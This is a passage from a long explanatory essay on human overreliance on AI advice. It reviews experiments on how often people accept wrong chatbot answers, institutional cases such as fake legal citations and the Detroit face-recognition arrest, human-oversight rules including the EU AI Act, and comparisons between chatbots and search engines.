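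Their confidence is harder to defend. People with access to the AI rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, but their accuracy was only about five points higher. People were also not significantly less confident when they happened to get more of the faulty answers. They seem to have underestimated how often the AI was wrong, and anyone who does that will check too little, even if they sensibly weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

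### What the 80 per cent leaves out

Shaw and Nave's follow rates, 92.7 per cent for right advice and 79.8 per cent for wrong advice, come from this first experiment and cover only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chat, about half of the total. People who trusted AI more opened it more often, and people who enjoy effortful thinking opened it less. So those who didn't ask for help might have rejected far more of the wrong answers if they had seen them.

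The rate also includes people who would have given the same wrong answer alone. There were probably many of them, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

Comparing all the puzzles, whether or not people opened the chat, avoids both problems, because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned who had access to the AI and when it was wrong. That comparison gives the 14-point loss. If a faulty AI affected only the 53 per cent of puzzles on which people consulted it, the loss on those puzzles was about 27 points. On that assumption, in every 100 consultations with a faulty AI, people followed the wrong answer about 80 times but gave only about 27 fewer right answers than they would have without it.

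Shaw and Nave count every case in which someone consulted the AI and followed its wrong answer as cognitive surrender. Across the three experiments, people did this in 73.2 per cent of the consultations in which the AI was wrong. But Shaw and Nave didn't observe how hard anyone thought. Their count includes people who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing, as well as people who copied the answer without checking it. The experiments show that people often adopt wrong answers, but give only indirect evidence that they do so without scrutiny.

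### Less time, more money

In the second experiment, with 485 people, those under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, although a deadline should make people check less because it leaves them less time. People with only 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice in 72.3 per cent of consultations, compared with 74.6 per cent for people with no limit. Time pressure lowered accuracy generally, but there was still a large gap in accuracy between puzzles the AI got right and those it got wrong.

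Rewards and feedback had a much clearer effect. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2 per cent, compared with 87.6), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

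The experiment combined the money and the feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. In the inequality, money raises the loss from a wrong answer, while feedback helps people estimate how often the AI is wrong.

Even with both, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the stakes were still tiny. People with the same incentives solved 64 per cent of the puzzles on their own, so we can use that as the chance that a check would find an error. If a participant knows that the AI is wrong half of the time, a check is worth 50% × 64% × 20 cents, or 6.4 cents, leaving the lottery aside. That pays for about eight seconds at $30 an hour. People who accept a wrong answer under these conditions may be lazy, or they may think checking isn't worth their time. We can't tell from this experiment how they would act with $5,000 at stake.

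Differences between participants also fit the inequality fairly well. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which makes sense if they thought errors were rare. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test did better when the AI was wrong, and they are presumably more likely to find an error when they look. People who like effortful thinking did better too, perhaps because checking feels like less effort to them. These are correlations, and other explanations are possible, but they suggest that "cognitive surrender" may cover several reasons for not checking.

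### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who can't check an answer can decline to answer, or put off the decision until she knows more, instead of accepting it. Shaw and Nave didn't measure this, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that did.

Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People seldom write about these details online, and they were chosen for that reason, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants could always say they didn't know.

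In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers that the model had produced earlier. This time people declined 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent with it.

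Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2 per cent. Some people with AI must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. If the AI had only supplied answers to people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", the share of right answers would not have fallen.

In one of the experiments, people also rated their confidence. Without AI, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28 per cent of questions they got right. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10 per cent.

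The study used questions that the model gets wrong, so people who stopped saying "I don't know" can't have been responding sensibly to good advice. That explanation would have been plausible if the AI had usually been right.

Accepting the AI's advice could still have been sensible, because participants had reason to think it was good. They didn't know which model they were using or that the researchers had picked questions to defeat it, and they had little way of telling that film details were a weak spot. Confidence of 76 per cent would be about right for many chatbots on many subjects. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often got most of these questions right, although all those tested failed on the hardest one, about a character's vehicle in an Italian comedy. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people give up saying "I don't know"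 to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

In the first two experiments, a wrong answer also carried no penalty. Like a model taking one of the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, participants could only gain by guessing. In three later experiments, some participants therefore gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

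The stakes helped a little. In the experiment that reminded participants of the rule before every question, participants with AI consulted the AI for 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3 without stakes. They declined 8 per cent of the questions instead of 2, and got 16 per cent right instead of 11. They still got about 76 per cent wrong and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost only about half a cent per question because they declined 41 per cent, though they too would have done better to decline every question.

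AI advice can affect people who didn't ask for it. In the last experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summary above search results. When no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35 to 1 per cent, and accuracy fell from 27 to 7 per cent. Everyone in the AI group saw the wrong answers, so this result doesn't have the selection problem in Shaw and Nave's follow rates.

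### Checking with web search a click away

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, but Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The chatbot's answer to each question was already on the screen, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button beside each answer opened a web search for the question, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

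Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199 people, 82 visited at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, and 63 never visited one. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions, a mistake that Liu and colleagues also saw in their sceptical participants.

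Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the user, not the answer. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people ignore whether checking is worth the effort. All six questions were obscure, and a correct answer to any of them earned the same 10 pence, so someone who weighed the effort against the reward had reason to check either all of the answers or none. Participants did visit a larger number of ordinary websites for questions they thought would be hard for a chatbot. The role of trust is also less certain than it looks, because participants rated their trust after the task. Some may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes.

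People may also check less often than the sample suggests. Most of those who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and people who know researchers are recording their browsing may be more diligent than usual.

The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" People were no less likely to check the warm chatbot's answers, but they agreed with it more when it was wrong. The odds of agreement were roughly twice as high, after allowing for differences such as trust and confidence. This is some of the evidence that Ibrahim and colleagues' work on warm models lacked, since they measured only the models' errors. It is fairly weak evidence, because the result only just reached statistical significance and warmth had no significant effect on how many of those questions people got right. (With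 four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.)

Checking also helped less than one might expect. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. People who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the difference may come from the people rather than the tools.

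Ordinary searches failed partly because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread. For example, they asked which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. They counted Colombia as the right answer, but the faulty chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia list gave the same answer. Many participants, who had seen the chatbot's answer first, said they decided by looking for agreement between sources. Someone who searched until she found a page that agreed with the chatbot could have stopped at Wikipedia and got the question wrong despite checking.

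## Cost pressure and convenience inside institutions

The people in those experiments decided for themselves whether to check an answer. In an organisation, one person may decide how much checking to require, another does it, and a third suffers if it misses an error. The organisation can then rely on a system that hardly any of its members trust.

### How an office comes to rely on a program it doubts

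Suppose a council decides 12,000 claims for housing support a year. Eight caseworkers share the claims, spend an hour on each, and wrongly refuse 2 per cent of claimants, or 240 people. A vendor offers a program that drafts the decisions, and discloses that it wrongly refuses 5 per cent.

The council buys the program on a business case that cuts the caseworkers from eight to two. The cut limits the time for each review before anyone has asked how long a review takes. The two caseworkers have 3,000 hours a year between them, which allows 15 minutes per claim, but a proper check takes 40 minutes. They check three claims in eight and sign the rest unread. If a proper check catches 90 per cent of wrong refusals, about 400 of the program's 600 wrong refusals still go out.

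A caseworker signs every letter, so officially a person has reviewed each decision. When a newspaper finds a family that went without the money because the council wrongly turned them away, the council can name the caseworker who signed.

Assume that a caseworker costs £40,000 a year, the program costs £60,000, and each wrong refusal costs the claimant £1,000:

| | Eight caseworkers, no program | Program, six caseworkers who check every claim | Program, two caseworkers who check what they can |
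|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 240 | 60 | about 400 |
| Cost to the council | £320,000 | £300,000 | £140,000 |
| Loss to claimants | £240,000 | £60,000 | about £400,000 |
| Total | £560,000 | £360,000 | about £540,000 |

With six caseworkers, the program would save the council a little money and spare three-quarters of the people the council used to refuse wrongly. Checking less saves the council another £160,000 but costs claimants about £340,000. Somebody could defend even the arrangement that is cheapest for the council, because its total cost is slightly lower than the old office's, but the council gains at the claimants' expense.

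Nobody in this example has a false belief about the program. The director knows its error rate and the caseworkers complain about it daily.

### Four explanations

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote a book on AI that doesn't work as its sellers claim, explain why institutions buy such tools. In *AI Snake Oil*, an interview by Hendrix (2024), Narayanan says that "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions". His example is a personnel department that receives hundreds or thousands of applications for each job. He thinks many hiring tools are little more than elaborate random number generators, but they reduce the pile to ten names and give the department an "excuse" for the list. He told TIME that people should look at the demand for such products, because supply will follow it. On this account, the buyer cares more about finishing the task than about accuracy.

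*The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), by the economist Dan Davies, explains why nobody corrects the system afterwards. It describes "accountability sinks", in which an institution leaves a decision to a rule or procedure. The employees customers can reach have no power to change the decision, and the managers who could change it never hear the complaints. A family refused housing support may spend an hour on the phone with an employee who agrees that the decision is absurd but cannot change it.

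In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame once a failure becomes public, despite having had little control over the machine. This protects the system's reputation.

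Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. He argues that people mostly can't do the job these documents give them, so requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and moves responsibility from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it.

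Elish and Davies appear to disagree, since she expects a scapegoat and he expects that nobody will answer for the decision at all.

### Four cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. His count was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't consider this a major problem. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better AI models and tools. According to Charlotin's notes to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers only fake citations that a court has dealt with, so it can't be used to work out how often lawyers file them.

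Most of the cases also have little to do with institutions. In October, the legal-data company Vaquill counted 885 American entries from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. But some cases do involve public bodies. CNews' *В Великобритании идут десятки судов с выдуманными нейросетями законами и показаниями свидетелей* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian investigation, reports at least 25 cases of AI-invented material in the courts of England and Wales in 2026. In one, an acting senior prosecutor cited a precedent that didn't exist. In another, a police officer told Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge cry, and gave it a transcript of interviews with a woman whose former husband had threatened her with a knife.

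A lawyer who saves time by not checking AI's work can lose a client's case. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which the defence lawyer's brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court challenged him, he filed two more documents, each with a false citation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a trial, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in costs. She found that he had known, or been aware of a high probability, that using AI in this way would produce false citations.

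Consultants can pass on unchecked work in the same way. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 with the Australian government. Its report on automated penalties in the country's welfare system contained references to research that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an outside legal academic, found the errors after the government published the report. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, GPT-4o, but it kept the same recommendations. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases where AI fabrications embarrassed governments.

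In the third case, Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because face-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. It was the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. The city's police chief had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Afterwards he told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, and the three companies behind the system also blamed its operators.

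In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care too early, and that managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the program only helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, and the case is still unresolved.

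The families also say that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are overturned, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. The reversal rate isn't the program's error rate, because patients with strong cases are the most likely to appeal. The appeal rate matters more to the argument, because if it is really that low, the insurer hardly ever has to pay for a mistake.

| Case | Who saved time or money | Who had the job of checking | Who bore the loss |
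|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark brief | The lawyer | The same lawyer | His client, then the lawyer |
| Australian report | Deloitte | Deloitte, then the government department | Taxpayers, less the refund |
| Detroit arrest | The police | The detective | The arrested man |
| Care after hospital (alleged) | The insurer | Its medical reviewers | Patients and their families |

Using AI can save the writer effort but give the reader more work, even when no fabrication causes a wrong decision. CNews quotes Law Society president Brett Dixon complaining that courts now receive 60 rambling pages from an AI instead of three from a lawyer.

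### How well the explanations fit

Narayanan's account fits hiring and the best-known of the legal cases, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). According to Charlotin's database, the lawyers in that case turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal decisions. The account fits Deloitte less well, since a large consulting firm can afford to check its footnotes. Calling every organisation that adopts a flawed tool broken would explain nothing. It is more useful to say that such tools appeal wherever there is more work than paid hours to do it, which can happen in a prosperous firm that has set its prices or targets too tightly. Kapoor also allows for deliberate choice, telling Hendrix that social media companies aren't fooled by AI's false promise and calculate when and where to use it.

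The Detroit case closely matches Elish's description, because the people who chose the software blamed a detective who had not chosen it. The trademark case does not match, because the lawyer had complete control over his brief and could have looked up all 60 cases. In *Mata*, the court fined the firm along with its two lawyers. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a post on Brinsa's blog, describes a case that is harder to classify. A court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over invented quotations but spared his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The policy may have protected the firm better than it protected readers of the brief. But the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he was hardly powerless. Whether someone is a scapegoat depends on whether they had the time, knowledge and authority to catch the error.

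Davies's account fits the insurance case as the families describe it. No single reviewer is publicly associated with the refusals, and so few patients appeal that the company learns little from them. Elish and Davies may both be right about different kinds of failure. An innocent man's arrest is public, so somebody has to answer for it, but a refusal that nobody appeals leads to no inquiry. Four cases can't establish this, particularly as each became known only because a court, a journalist or an outside academic took notice, and the table omits organisations whose errors nobody traces.

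False belief still plays a part in these cases. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Detroit may have had both problems, with a chief who knew the system was usually wrong and officers who thought it was usually right. Correcting the officers' belief could have prevented the arrest.

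### A company that doubled its output

Less checking doesn't always lead to measurable damage. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time output per developer had nearly doubled.

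The reviewers could not keep up. Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It filled the gap mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
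| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The usual signs of more errors did not appear at the company, contrary to what the council's example would suggest. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before. Reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly as a share of the total. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

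The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. By the end, an extra 21 per cent of pull requests went without human review. If one in 20 of those had broken the product in an obvious way, the revert rate would have risen by about one percentage point, which would probably have shown up among nearly 200,000 pull requests. Reviewers also didn't simply approve the AI-written changes they looked at. He and colleagues found that these changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging.

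But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and is more likely to when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because a lenient reviewer approves good and bad changes alike.

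The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate stays flat or falls. By one estimate, each developer was producing 1.8 times as many pull requests by April 2026 and 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts per pull request had fallen by about a fifth.

The automated reviewers may have caught as many faults as the tired humans they replaced. If so, the company still had a check on its reliance on AI, and a count of human reviews overstates the danger. The company could test this by planting known faults in some pull requests and recording which reviewers caught them.

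The study gives some support to the idea that workload matters more than institutional failure. The company was successful and had no limits on its AI budget, and it created the extra work itself by setting a target for the number of merged changes, regardless of how carefully anyone had read them. It also had an advantage that many institutions lack. Unlike the Detroit police, who could not reverse an arrest, its engineers could run code to see whether it worked and reverse a bad change with another pull request.

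### Rules that require a human overseer

Governments have mostly responded to the risk of unchecked automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green sorts the policies he examined into three kinds. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and an agency can satisfy these by having somebody click a button. Others require that a person be free to depart from the machine's advice. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the overseer can override the system, understands how it works and doesn't rely on it too much.

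He doubts that any of these works reliably. People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, explanations can make them trust bad advice more, and automation bias persists after training. A deeper problem is that an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes. But he notes that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Much of the research also concerns older software that produced risk scores, so its findings may not apply to systems that can show their sources.

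Green's claim that oversight rules shield flawed systems from criticism rests mainly on how institutions defend themselves. The Austrian employment service praises its algorithm's objectivity, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when critics object. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that can't change any sentence serves no purpose. These examples show that institutions use the human reviewer as a defence, but not that they would have given up their systems without it. The lawyers and consultants in the other cases needed no oversight rule to start using AI.

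The European Union's AI Act goes further than most of the policies in Green's survey, because it mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

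These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, policing and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the change. Even then, the duties will not cover many uses of AI, since a chatbot that drafts a legal brief or a consultant's report is not normally a high-risk system.

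Awareness could help the London officers, who overestimated the quality of the matches. Even they may not benefit much, because a lesson about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's flight simulator. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that fake citations keep appearing in lawyers' filings despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

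Awareness would change almost nothing for the council's caseworkers. They already know that the program is often wrong and have full authority to override it, but they have 15 minutes for a check that takes 40. The duty to give overseers "support" might help them if regulators take it to include time. Article 14 does require extra work for certain face-recognition systems, since two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. In 2024, Detroit's police settled the wrongly arrested man's lawsuit and agreed not to arrest people on a face-recognition match alone, so officers need other evidence whatever they believe about the software.

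Green would require an agency, before buying an algorithm, to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved its case. Under this proposal, the council would have to test two caseworkers on a sample of claims with known errors, allowing 15 minutes per claim. It would find that they miss about two-thirds of the wrong refusals, and would have to defend that figure or hire four more people.

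## Chatbots compared with search engines, GPS and expert systems

People acted on errors made by Skitka's cockpit aid and Detroit's face-recognition software, neither of which could hold a conversation. Chatbots therefore didn't create overreliance, but they may make it worse. To find out, researchers have to compare a chatbot with whatever people would otherwise have used.

### What a fair comparison requires

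Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether a museum opens on Mondays, and another 100 use a search engine. The chatbot wrongly says yes, and 60 people go and find the museum closed. The search engine leads to the museum's own page, which gives the right hours, and only five people misread it and go. The chatbot has done more harm, but this doesn't show that people believe chatbots more readily than web pages, because the people using the search engine never saw the wrong answer. A researcher could test that by showing another 100 people a web page with the same wrong hours. If 60 of them go, people accept the error equally readily from either source.

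The first comparison combines how often a tool is wrong with how often people accept its wrong advice, which is what someone choosing between two tools needs to know. Testing whether people overtrust chatbots more requires the second comparison, which gives both tools the same error and so measures only how often people accept it.

Comparisons of these tools must also use the same task, because people check a tool's output more when checking is easy or the stakes are high. Researchers should record what people do, since the trust people report only weakly predicts their behavior.

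### Search engines

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery business and to choose between two SUVs. The better one had more cargo space for its length. Each person made five such choices, using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, a language model current at the time.

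The language-model tool roughly halved the time per choice, from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the first four choices, its users were right 95.3 per cent of the time and search-engine users 92.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. For the fifth choice, the researchers picked a vehicle that the model tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model often gave its cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. On this choice, 93 per cent of search-engine users were right, compared with only 47 per cent of language-model users.

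The search records show that the 47 per cent of users who chose correctly had received a correct answer from the model, so they had no mistake to spot. The model's answer depended on how people worded the question. The other 27 of the 51 users received the wrong figure and chose the wrong vehicle, which puts the wrong-advice acceptance rate at about 100 per cent. None of them asked about the figure again, although it was suspiciously small for a large SUV.

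Like the first museum comparison, this one doesn't show that people are more credulous with a language model. Most people using the search engine found the right figure, but they might have accepted a wrong one just as readily if they had seen it on a manufacturer's page.

The faster tool was worth using only if mistakes cost little. Over all five choices, accuracy averaged about 86 per cent with the language model and 92 per cent with the search engine. The language model saved 1.8 minutes per choice, worth 90 cents at $30 an hour, but led to about seven extra mistakes per 100 choices. Using it therefore made sense only if a mistake cost less than about $13, and buying the wrong vehicle costs far more. But the researchers had made one choice in five difficult for the model. If only one in 50 had been difficult, the two groups would have been about equally accurate and the language model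 would have been clearly better because it saved time.

Users' ratings did not reveal the problem. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, and the language model's users enjoyed the experience much more, rating it 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10 for the search engine's users.

In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool built on the older GPT-3 to make three choices. Some participants saw plain text. Others saw figures in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50 per cent or less, and some of these participants also saw the remaining figures in green. On the last choice, the tool's first answer often contained a mistake, and 26 per cent of people with plain text were right, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw only red and 58 per cent of those who saw both colours.

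The colours helped because they prompted people to ask again. Asking again worked unusually well in this study because the researchers had given the model the correct figures for every query after the first. Even so, more than four in ten people in the coloured groups chose the wrong vehicle. In ordinary use, the same chatbot might repeat its mistake when asked again. The final version of the study, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), reaches the same conclusions.

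In *Trusting the Search*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) had 21 people look up three health questions with Google and three with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 without web access. Participants reported significantly more trust in ChatGPT. But both the questions and the answers differed between the two tools, so ChatGPT may have given better answers and deserved the higher trust.

### Search pages with AI summaries

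Search pages now often show an AI summary above the links, so people use a search engine and a language model together. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested such pages with 261 people. Each person had to answer a medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group saw ten ordinary links. Another also saw a summary by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had instructed to answer the question wrongly. A third had the links, the faulty summary and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but did not give the answer.

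Bink and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the coach would help, but it did not significantly increase the number of correct answers or lead people to explore the search results more. People engaged with it seriously, but chatting took time away from reading the results. Many also wanted a quick answer instead of questions about how to find one.

*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) tested summaries, made as accurate as possible, above the results of a social science search engine. People shown the summaries clicked on slightly fewer results and reworded their searches slightly less often, but most of the differences were inconclusive. Even a clear drop in clicks could mean either that people checked less or that the summaries spared them from opening irrelevant papers.

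*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares searching and asking more fairly. Participants judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were right, and the researchers knew which answers contained errors. Participants had one of three aids: the full document, passages a search program had picked from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer.

People worked faster with the passages than with the full document and judged about as well. They were also quick with the explanation, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. Long answers could make this worse. The task was the same with all three kinds of help, and the researchers measured decisions instead of opinions. However, the explanation gave a verdict that could be wrong, while the passages left people to reach their own, so the comparison doesn't test credulity alone.

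### The same words in a different format

Researchers can keep the error the same by changing only how the text appears. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, which reports two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants judged short answers to general questions. Some read them as encyclopedia pages, some watched a chatbot type them out, and others heard a voice assistant speak them. Half of the answers contained mistakes, such as advising people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them.

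People found the text more credible when it came from the chatbot or the voice assistant, largely because they were worse at telling inaccurate answers from accurate ones. The evidence is stronger for the voice assistant, which made inaccurate answers harder to identify in both experiments, than for the chatbot, which made them significantly harder to identify only in the second. Labeling the sources as ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, rather than leaving them unbranded, made no difference.

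However, when the researchers asked how trustworthy each source was in general, people ranked online encyclopedias first, even though they were best at spotting errors in Wikipedia. A survey of trust alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that Wikipedia's errors put them most at risk.

In an earlier experiment, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 people four short texts laid out like ChatGPT, like Wikipedia or as plain text. The layout made no difference to how competent or trustworthy people found the texts. (ChatGPT had written half of the texts, and people found these clearer and more engaging than the ones from Wikipedia.) But the texts contained no major errors, and participants saw still images instead of watching the words appear. Either difference from Anderl's experiments could explain the conflicting results.

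The lack of errors probably matters. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people two true and two false health texts as still images, so participants didn't see the words appear. Format didn't affect the credibility of the true texts, which fits the result from Huschens and colleagues. It did affect the credibility of the false ones, such as a claim that 80 per cent of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. On a scale from 1 to 5, the false texts averaged 2.17 as an online article, 2.56 as a conversation with ChatGPT and 2.83 as a forum post.

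A false claim was therefore most credible when it seemed to come from another person. The forum posts also showed votes and a username that suggested medical expertise, so their conversational style may not be why people found them more credible. All three averages were below the midpoint of the scale, so people tended to doubt the false claims in every format.

The way text appears on screen may also affect how credible it seems. In one of two experiments in *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 1,059 people in Germany read accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They found it more credible when it appeared gradually, like a live chat, than all at once, whether it supposedly came from a chatbot or a scientist. But they trusted the scientist more, with an average of 5.64 out of 7 compared with 5.11 for the chatbot. The chat format seems to raise credibility,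 while knowing that a machine is answering seems to lower it, so experiments that combine the two differently can easily produce conflicting results.

The other experiment, with 508 people, tested a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answer. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they had absorbed what they were told about the data, but excluding them did not change the result. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment also did not lower trust. But the answer in the sunscreen experiment was correct, so doubting it would not have made anyone better informed. The disclaimer might have been more useful beside a false answer that readers had some reason to question.

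All four of these studies measured ratings, so we can't infer from a gap of 0.4 points on a five-point scale how many people would stop taking their blood-pressure tablets.

### Expert systems and GPS

An expert system applies rules that specialists have written down, for example to diagnose an illness or assess a legal claim. More than 20 years before ChatGPT appeared, Jaap Dijkstra studied people who agreed with such software when it was wrong (*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, 1999). The aid in Skitka's flight simulator was even simpler, and students often followed its wrong directives.

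GPS is even less conversational. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its GPS receiver lost the connection to its antenna and the crew kept trusting the position on the display. They accepted it without a friendly or eloquent explanation. A driver who follows a navigation device past a "road closed" sign makes the same kind of mistake. Drivers and ships' officers also have other tasks to attend to, like the people in Parasuraman's complacency experiment.

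Accidents like these prove that people can rely heavily on a machine that doesn't talk like a person, but not how often they do. Suppose a navigation device directs 1,000 drivers to a collapsed bridge, and 998 see the barrier and turn round. Newspapers will report on the other two. Only 0.2 per cent of the drivers followed the wrong advice, but nobody can calculate that rate without counting the drivers who turned round, and nobody counts them.

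People accept many errors from machines that can't converse, so overreliance doesn't require fluent conversation. Fluent conversation may still increase it, as the experiments with false texts suggest.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The comparisons differ in almost every respect that matters:

| Comparison | Task | Error | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model and search engine (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Choosing a vehicle | Wrong cargo space, mainly from the model | Choices | 47% right with the model, 93% with the search engine |
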